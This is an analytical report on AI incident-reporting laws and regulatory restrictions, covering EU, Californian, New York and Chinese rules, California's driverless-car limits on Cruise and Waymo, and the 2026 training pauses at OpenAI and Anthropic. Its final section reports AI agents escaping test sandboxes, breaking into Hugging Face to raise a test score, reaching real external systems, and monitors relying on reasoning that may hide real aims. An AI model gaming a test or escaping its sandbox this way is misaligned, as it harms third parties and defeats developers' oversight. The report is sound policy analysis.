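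The weak part is now the mileage, which is an estimate based on an industry association's figures and Waymo's announcements. The 2025 total uses the average of two values for Waymo's share of all driverless miles, 49% and 68%. With the lower share, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and with the higher one about 7.5. The rate falls in both cases, by more than half with the lower share and by a fifth with the higher one. A duty to report incidents but not exposure, such as miles driven, would therefore leave incident rates uncertain.

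Companies can also report only the incidents they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Incident records miss a larger share of deliberate misuse, because attackers don't report it and failed attempts may go unnoticed.

A reporting duty also affects which incidents get recorded. In the data Mengesha and colleagues used for large financial firms, 87% of recorded security incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed data breaches. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that firms investigate breaches thoroughly because they must disclose them, and deal with failed attacks internally. If AI companies did the same, a regulator would learn about injuries but not near misses.

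## Incident-reporting laws: deadlines, definitions and powers to restrict

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. These reports should be more reliable than press coverage, but the laws mostly cover rare and severe events, and none sets a number of incidents at which a restriction begins. An authority running a feedback rule would need more data than these laws provide and, in California and New York, powers that the state laws don't grant.

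### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. Companies can meet the second duty by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by showing in some other way that they comply. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models.

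*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws with Chinese rules. The table combines its account with Sidhu and colleagues' reading of the definitions, Mengesha and colleagues' survey of publication duties, and the legal wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

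| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California |
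| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days | "Without undue delay"; in the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, graduated deadlines for other harms | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, otherwise 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | State authorities |
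| Publication | No duty to publish or pool reports | No duty to publish or pool reports | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The start date of Article 73 is not entirely clear. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the postponed rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

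Article 73 is not among the postponed sections. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore lists the reporting duty for AI in regulated products as already in force. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

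The central bank is probably right in practice. The postponed sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market from almost the whole Act unless their design changes significantly after the later dates, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells recruitment software today can therefore argue that it has no duty to report incidents until it redesigns the product after December 2027.

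The definitions also leave out many incidents. The EU's definition covers only harm that has already happened, so near misses don't count. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the files that make it work) or the loss of control of a model is reportable only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which is reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

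Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with California's definition. A single suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify. Under definitions this narrow, either state would probably receive no reports in most months, whereas Austin had dozens of hospital admissions a day on which to base its rule.

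### What the deadlines leave out

These deadlines limit only the reporting part of the total delay, because the Article 73 period starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Reporting and response can therefore take up to 22 days for an ordinary serious incident, 17 for a death and 9 for a disruption of critical infrastructure, not counting the time needed to detect the incident. If a company takes a month to notice that its system is harming patients, 52 days can pass between the first injury and the authority's response.

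This is very slow for harm that grows by itself. Under Casella's condition, even a 22-day delay is short enough only if the harm takes at least 98 days to double.

Companies will also argue about when they became aware of an incident. The Commission's guidance, which the Act required by 2 August 2025, is supposed to settle this. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented a draft eight weeks late, and Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

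Article 73 encourages early reports in two ways. A provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must also inform the authority before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause, so a company that wants to experiment with fixes has a good reason to report quickly.

Authorities can decide in much less than seven days when their powers are clear and the danger is obvious. The US aviation regulator closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001 (Ortega, 2025, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*). After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation. In most AI incidents, though, officials will first have to work out whether the AI caused the harm.

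### Who can order a restriction

A duty to report gives an authority information but no power to act on it. In the EU, that power comes from other provisions, which allow a national market surveillance authority to withdraw, recall or ban a high-risk system that presents a serious risk.

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the same powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These systems include most well-known chatbots. The office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the office's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the underlying model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

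The usual process for issuing an order starts with a reasonable suspicion that a company has broken the Act. The AI Office investigates, sends the company its preliminary findings, and may then order corrective measures within a reasonable period. If a national authority asks the office to intervene, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. If a company's incidents rise while it obeys every rule, this procedure would give the AI Office nothing to enforce.

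Article 75b could accommodate a feedback rule, though nobody seems to have designed it for that purpose. It allows the AI Office to make binding the commitments that a company offers during an investigation. A chatbot company could promise to limit access whenever its incident rate passes a threshold, and to lift the limit once the rate has fallen far enough. If it broke the promise, the office could fine it and reopen the case. But this works only after the office has opened an investigation, and only for commitments that help the company comply with the Act.

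California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on fines of up to $1 million under SB 53 and up to $3 million for repeat violations under RAISE. Neither law creates a power to take a model off the market.

### China's four levels

China comes closest in form to the lockdown-level model. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. China has used the same four phases for natural disasters and public-health emergencies.

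The resemblance to Austin's stages is mostly superficial, however. Austin's stages followed the rate of admissions, while the Chinese level depends on how severe a single incident is, so a hundred minor incidents in one week would presumably all stay at the lowest level. The Chinese guidelines are also not binding.

Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU and the two American states as of May 2026, but Zhang and colleagues write that Chinese regulations already require incident reports. They may disagree because they differ on whether general cybersecurity rules count.

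A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI comes closer to using trigger thresholds. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds safeguards, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. But these lines depend on how the model performs in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues deliberately prefer such precautions, comparing their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

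Chinese regulators have restricted AI use without a formula. In early 2026, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national cyber-emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators could not recall software that anybody can copy, so they restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, which had to comply. Other governments could restrict open-weight models in their own offices in the same way, but this would not affect most private use.

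### Why companies may report less

A company's financial incentive to withhold reports can be very strong. Suppose that one more report would trigger a restriction costing a company $50 million. Hiding the incident saves money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is less than $50 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too low to deter this, even if discovery were certain. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, enough to deter it if the chance of discovery is above one in six. Lawsuits and employees who talk to journalists also make hiding incidents riskier.

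A company that wants to report fewer incidents can usually classify them narrowly instead of hiding them outright. Under SB 53, the developer judges first whether a model's deception "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. Under Article 73, a provider can question whether its system caused the harm. act legal notes that the Commission has made clear that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may ease fears about liability, but it doesn't protect a company from restrictions.

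Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by protecting the people who report. American pilots can describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Denmark went further in 2001 and made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, but also confidential and free of penalties. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

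Danish air traffic had not become sixty times as dangerous. Investigators learned far more from the reports about what was going wrong, but a feedback rule based on the number of reports would have shut down the country's airports. Protected reporting therefore helps investigators find faults but is a poor measure of how often incidents occur.

It also protects individuals, whereas a restriction on an AI model falls on the company. A law promising companies that no report would ever lead to a restriction would eliminate the feedback rule. A regulator could instead protect reports of near misses, use them only to find faults, and base its thresholds for restriction on deaths and injuries, which hospitals and the police can partly check.

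Mandatory reports backed by penalties can work too, even for near misses. Ortega describes an American nuclear operator that notified the regulator in 2024 because a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown. One example can't show how many such events go unreported, but the regulator is well placed to find out because it has kept at least two inspectors at every plant since the Three Mile Island accident.

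The EU's AI Office has some of the same powers. It can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff, demand access to its AI systems and appoint outside experts. Regularly checking random samples of chat logs would probably improve reporting more than raising fines, though it would create privacy problems that inspecting a nuclear plant does not.

### Ortega's proposal

Ortega proposes a mandatory incident regime for the United States, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. The company might claim that the model can't help a person who lacks cybersecurity expertise attack a power grid. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the claims in the case.

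The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause, and order all relevant AI companies to improve their safeguards.

This would fill some of the gaps in the existing laws. The agency would hear about near misses, and within a day instead of two weeks. Companies would also largely define what counts as an incident before anything went wrong, which leaves less room for argument afterwards.

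The proposal has a serious flaw as a source of incident rates, however, because its definition of an incident depends on what each company has claimed. Ortega acknowledges that companies would gain by making as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would stop the most obvious evasion, but a cautious company that makes many specific claims could still report more incidents than a careless one with a more dangerous model.

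Repeated incidents are an even bigger problem. The first successful attack on a power grid disproves the claim that the model can't help with one, so the company has to withdraw or weaken the claim. It is then unclear whether a tenth attack would weaken any remaining claim, so the count could fall while the misuse continued.

Ortega also leaves open how actively companies must look for incidents, how strong the evidence has to be, and whether the regime covers open-weight models. On the suggested notification form, companies would describe the events, their effects and the countermeasures taken, but not how much the model is used. Ortega designed the regime to investigate individual threats to national security rather than to measure trends. But a feedback rule would need a fixed list of events shared by all companies, a count of every occurrence, and regular usage figures for each model.

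## California's driverless cars: restrictions after incidents

California comes closest to having adjustable limits on a deployed AI system. Since April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has been able to restrict how many driverless cars a company runs and where and when they drive, and to lift the restrictions later. In November it barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, from the state's freeways but let it keep using other roads. The DMV had no such option three years earlier, when another company's cars caused trouble.

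### Cruise and the all-or-nothing permit

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could act against a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV did this to only two companies. The first, Pony.ai, lost a permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. About a year later, it got permission to drive again with a safety driver on board.

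In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run its taxis commercially around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. Taking every car off the road seemed too drastic, so the DMV and Cruise agreed on a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, which halved exposure to the cars but did not fix their faults.

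On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath and dragged the person about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

The DMV and Cruise disagreed about what video Cruise showed officials at a meeting the day after the collision. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the video ended with the car's first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's omission. By the DMV's account,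 it had incomplete information for ten of the 22 days between the collision and the order.

The suspension had no set length, and Cruise could still test with safety drivers, Automotive Fleet reported. But Cruise never regained its driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in late 2024, and in February 2025 the company announced it would not return. A lockdown-level model assumes that restricted activity can resume once the danger passes, but a company may not survive the strictest level, which gives a regulator a reason to hesitate before imposing it. Unlike Austin, California had no official levels between full operation and none.

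### The rules of April 2026

The new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, fill this gap. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets the DMV reduce a company's daily fleet in a given area, shrink the area itself, exclude types of road or weather, shorten the hours of operation, or require a person on board. The DMV can combine these measures as it likes. The rules don't group them into fixed levels or set a number of incidents that triggers any of them.

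The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice of a restriction, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard" or if a company has misrepresented safety information. The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules also do not define "unreasonable risk", the usual ground for revoking a permit.

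Companies now have to supply much more data:

| Data | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Collisions | The same deadlines as for federal crash reports |
| Miles driven by each car | Every quarter |
| Cars stuck in a traffic lane until a human drives them away | Every quarter |
| System failures that interfere with driving | Every quarter |
| Police notices of traffic violations | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the notice as urgent |
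| Answers to the DMV's questions about an incident | A reasonable time, or less if there may be an imminent hazard |

Previously, a company with a commercial permit had to report its crashes to the federal government but not to the DMV. The DMV learned of stuck cars only from social media and the news. It did collect reports of "disengagements", in which a test driver or the system switched off the automation. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary interventions and so revealed little about safety. Counting disengagements may even have discouraged test drivers from taking over.

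The new data still have two gaps that matter for a feedback rule. Mileage reports give each car's total but don't separate freeways from city streets. It is also unclear whether any of the quarterly reports would cover a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything, so the DMV would have to learn of it from the police, the public or the company.

The rules also require a company to drive at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply for a commercial permit. For trucks over 10,000 pounds, each step requires 500,000 miles. A company that already has a commercial permit must drive at least 25,000 more test miles before it can add a new type of road or a new area. Teamsters (2026) announced a lawsuit to overturn the rules for driverless trucks, arguing that the dangers are far greater with heavier vehicles.

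For ordinary cars, 50,000 miles is too short a test to show much about crashes. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 2025 rate of about 5.4 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driverless car would have a 76% chance of completing the test without a crash, and a car that crashed twice as often would still have a 58% chance. The decision therefore depends mostly on the "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the company must also submit.

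### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. The dates from April to June come from Waymo's own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and from the amended version that NHTSA received on 2 July. The autumn dates come mainly from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

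| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, Waymo cars drive past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee starts its review and restricts freeway driving until staff have improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo takes its driverless cars off freeways |
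| 17 June | Waymo files a recall report for 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to return to freeways with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
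| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

Waymo imposed the spring restrictions itself. It called them voluntary in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) and said it had notified state and federal regulators. A "recall" of this kind rarely involves taking a car to a workshop. Waymo owns the whole fleet and updated the software on every driverless car between 16 and 29 June.

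The DMV issued the November order. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it covers both commercial service and driverless testing. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and noted that they had continued after the corrective measures that followed 18 May. The attempt to pass the police also contributed to the decision.

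Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these three cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles County as the only places where Waymo had offered freeway rides. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists on board, according to *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026).

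Waymo's two recalls of 19 November apparently cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns police officers' hand signals at intersections, and Waymo had finished the software update for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no final fix on 30 November, when the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV has given no date for lifting its restriction.

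The time between the incident and the restriction varied considerably:

| | From incident to restriction | From restriction to official public account |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | 22 days | Same day |
| Waymo's own restriction, May 2026 | 1 day | 29 days, in the recall report |
| DMV's order, November 2026 | 6 days, counted from the Burlingame closure | 6 days |

The company acted fastest because it had the data and needed nobody's permission. The DMV took six days, still well under the 22 that Europe's AI Act allows for reporting and responding to an ordinary serious incident. However, the DMV took up to 41 days if the count starts from the first of the autumn incidents.

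In an epidemic that doubles every five days, a six-day delay would let cases more than double. Here it allowed at least three more incidents, all on 9 November, with no reported injuries. The public didn't hear of the order for another six days. That made no difference to its effect in California, because only Waymo had to obey it, whereas the public has to know about a lockdown to follow it. But passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin probably went on taking freeway rides that week without knowing that California considered such rides an imminent hazard.

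### A restriction without a number

Unlike Austin's officials, the DMV had no threshold to follow. It acted because one type of failure had returned after a repair.

A crash threshold would not have triggered the ban, because Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn lane closures. Driverless-car companies nationwide reported 927 crashes in twelve months, according to the Assembly's paper, and about 77 a month is enough for a useful rate. Serious crashes are far too rare for one, with seven in about five years. A car that drives past road workers at speed without crashing would not change either rate.

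A DMV count of the incursions themselves would be hard to interpret. They came in clusters of five, seven and three, probably because every car runs the same software and makes the same mistake at the same arrangement of cones, so seven incidents in a day may reflect one fault and a busy road. To calculate a rate, the DMV would also need the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, or at least their freeway miles, and the required reports contain neither.

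It is hard to tell whether June's software helped without knowing how many freeway miles Waymo drove before and after the update. Waymo's reports list 13 incidents in the roughly six months between the start of freeway service and 18 May, and 11 in the 20 weeks after service resumed, or about one every two weeks in both periods. If Waymo drove twice as many freeway miles in the second period, incidents per mile roughly halved, but if mileage stayed the same, the recall had almost no effect.

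An automatic trigger would still have been possible. A rule closing freeways to driverless cars after three incursions in one day would have taken effect on 5 November and prevented any of the 9 November incidents that happened in California. However, a good threshold is easy to find after the fact. A more natural rule for rare failures would use recurrence, for example by closing a type of road whenever a failure comes back within six months of its official repair. Companies would then know in advance what to expect, and the DMV wouldn't need a reliable incident rate.

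Deciding when to lift the restriction is harder. During a lockdown, infections continue at a lower level, so officials can watch hospital admissions fall towards the release threshold. Under a freeway ban, incursions by driverless cars stop on the first day, whether or not anyone has fixed the software, so a rule that lifted the ban when incidents fell would lift it immediately.

The DMV therefore asks for evidence of a repair before it reopens the freeways to Waymo, which has to show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Ordinary test driving will produce this evidence slowly. If Waymo's test cars cover 5% of the freeway miles that the whole fleet used to drive, then without a repair they would have about one incident in ten weeks, based on the autumn's rate of 11 in 40 days. There would be a 37% chance of ten weeks without an incident even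 if nothing had changed. Driving past many staged closures on a test track would be much more informative, as long as they resemble real ones.

The new powers would also allow a gradual return, first with a person on board, then with a small fleet in the daytime, and finally without limits. Each step would produce new data and limit the harm if the repair had failed. In June, by contrast, Waymo decided for itself when to return.

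### Whether the ban was justified

The argument against the ban is that Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers. By the company's own analysis, they have 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious ones than comparable human drivers. A passenger who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may take an ordinary taxi instead, and the ban could then cause more injuries than it prevents.

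How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody outside the company seems to have. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles and that the 82% also applies there. Every million miles that passengers switch to human drivers then adds 0.82 injury crashes. None of the 11 incursions led to a collision, but even if they were independent, that can't rule out a collision risk as high as 24% each, which would mean two or three collisions in 40 days. At that risk, the ban would prevent more collisions than it caused if it replaced fewer than about three million driverless miles in those 40 days. At a 5% risk, the threshold would be about 700,000 miles. A collision with road workers could also be much worse than an average injury crash, which favours the ban.

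The 82% figure is weaker evidence about freeways than it appears, because Waymo has offered freeway rides for only a year and in only five areas, so most of the miles in the comparison must come from city streets. An average over all driving can also hide one dangerous situation. A human driver with an excellent record who repeatedly drove through road works would still be a danger to the workers. Cruise also said its cars were safer than a human benchmark, based on more than 5 million miles, according to Government Fleet, but that comparison did not establish how its cars would respond to a person trapped underneath.

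The best argument for the DMV's decision is that the problem recurred after a repair. A first incident reveals a fault in the software, but a recurrence also suggests that the company doesn't understand the fault or can't test its fix properly. Construction zones apparently aren't the only example. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations happened after the update. The ban was also narrow, so Waymo could keep serving city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest.

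But publicity can sway a judgement of this kind more easily than it can a threshold. A video of the police incident, in which an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, had spread widely before the order became public. A regulator can treat two equally dangerous incidents very differently if only one is filmed. News coverage of driverless cars has matched California's official collision reports very poorly, so a regulator who responds to coverage would often impose restrictions at the wrong time. If the DMV published the list of incidents behind each order, it would be easier to check whether it applies the same standard to every company.

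### Why the DMV can enforce its limits

The DMV's permit system works well because very few companies operate driverless taxis. In June 2026, only one or two held a commercial permit, and six had received a permit to test without a driver. Each company needs a permit to operate, and the permit specifies where its cars may drive. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes how the DMV enlarged Waymo's territory in November 2025. Restricting a company can be as simple as amending its permit to reduce that territory.

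Companies would also find it difficult to evade the restrictions. The cars have licence plates, the quarterly report includes each car's miles, and a car with nobody at the wheel is easy to notice on a freeway. Under the order against Cruise, police could impound any car that drove under the suspended permit.

A company can also change the behaviour of its whole fleet centrally. Under the new rules, it must direct its cars to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of a message from local officials, which is faster than any government could clear a district of people. After a separate problem with flooded roads, Waymo used the same control to tighten its cars' weather limits as a stopgap. All of them had the change by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA.

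The weak point is again what companies have to disclose. The DMV can immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. This makes sense for safety, but when Waymo filed its recalls on 19 November, it gave the DMV legal grounds to take the recalled cars off every road in the state. Companies therefore have the same reason to delay a recall as to withhold an incident report. The penalty for misrepresenting safety information discourages this, and companies have reason to take it seriously after what happened to Cruise.

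The DMV may be less able to restrict driverless cars once companies sell them to private owners. The rules already provide for such sales, and they don't require the manufacturer to identify individual private cars in its mileage reports. The DMV could still order the manufacturer to disable a function, but thousands of owners would then lose part of a car they had paid for. Such a restriction would be much harder to impose than one that removes a single company's taxis from the freeway.

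## The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic: responses to single events and to forecasts

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back their most advanced AI without an order from any regulator. OpenAI acted mainly because agents had escaped from its test environments. Anthropic's largest step was a precaution it took before training its next model. Neither company used an incident rate, and they probably could not have, because there were so few incidents and the stakes were so high.

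Most of these restrictions applied to training and internal use, so they resemble a lockdown less closely than California's freeway ban on Waymo does.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training.

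OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the break-in, it stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then checked each type of job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

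OpenAI said it was also slowing down because it had concluded on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of cyberattacks at the level its safety framework calls Critical. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

OpenAI also introduced a standing rule for training runs and tests in which capable models use tools. Monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity. If the activity looks like a serious security violation and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run or test. Austin's officials, by contrast, could wait when admissions approached a threshold. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs and tests it covers. It relies partly on the model's written reasoning,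 which does not always reflect the model's real aims, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the one in July, but its response was broader. It stopped the affected run for good, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

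IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the conditions for restarting. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving this work to offline environments and having its strongest models attack them, which exposed further weaknesses.

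The alarm in September came quickly, but the incident happened only a month after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation. A problem had returned after a fix, as it had with Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Anthropic had incidents too. In July and August, it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. 北京商报 reports that the two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then paused non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work.

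On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage stating that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

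CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

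Incidents still played a part in the decision to slow down. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face break-in, which Amodei urged every leading developer to treat as if it had happened to them. The other was that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors.

The training delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the median postponement was only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate, but it is only about 5% to 7% of the 42-day delay, presumably because Anthropic's research continues during the delay and the later training run benefits from it. How well Anthropic uses the six weeks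 matters more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees from model development to safety and security.

The 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept it up. According to Lifland, it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that it would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

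In epidemic terms, the wait lengthens the time between generations without lowering the reproduction number. If a new model took 60 days to produce and the next one needed its help to start, a 14-day wait would slow growth by about a fifth but not stop it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

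### Triggers and release conditions

In every case, the company itself decided when to impose the restriction, and it also decides when to lift it.

| Step | Trigger | Lever | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The break-in at Hugging Face, and evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level | Some reinforcement learning paused for two weeks, largest run on hold | Safer research environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
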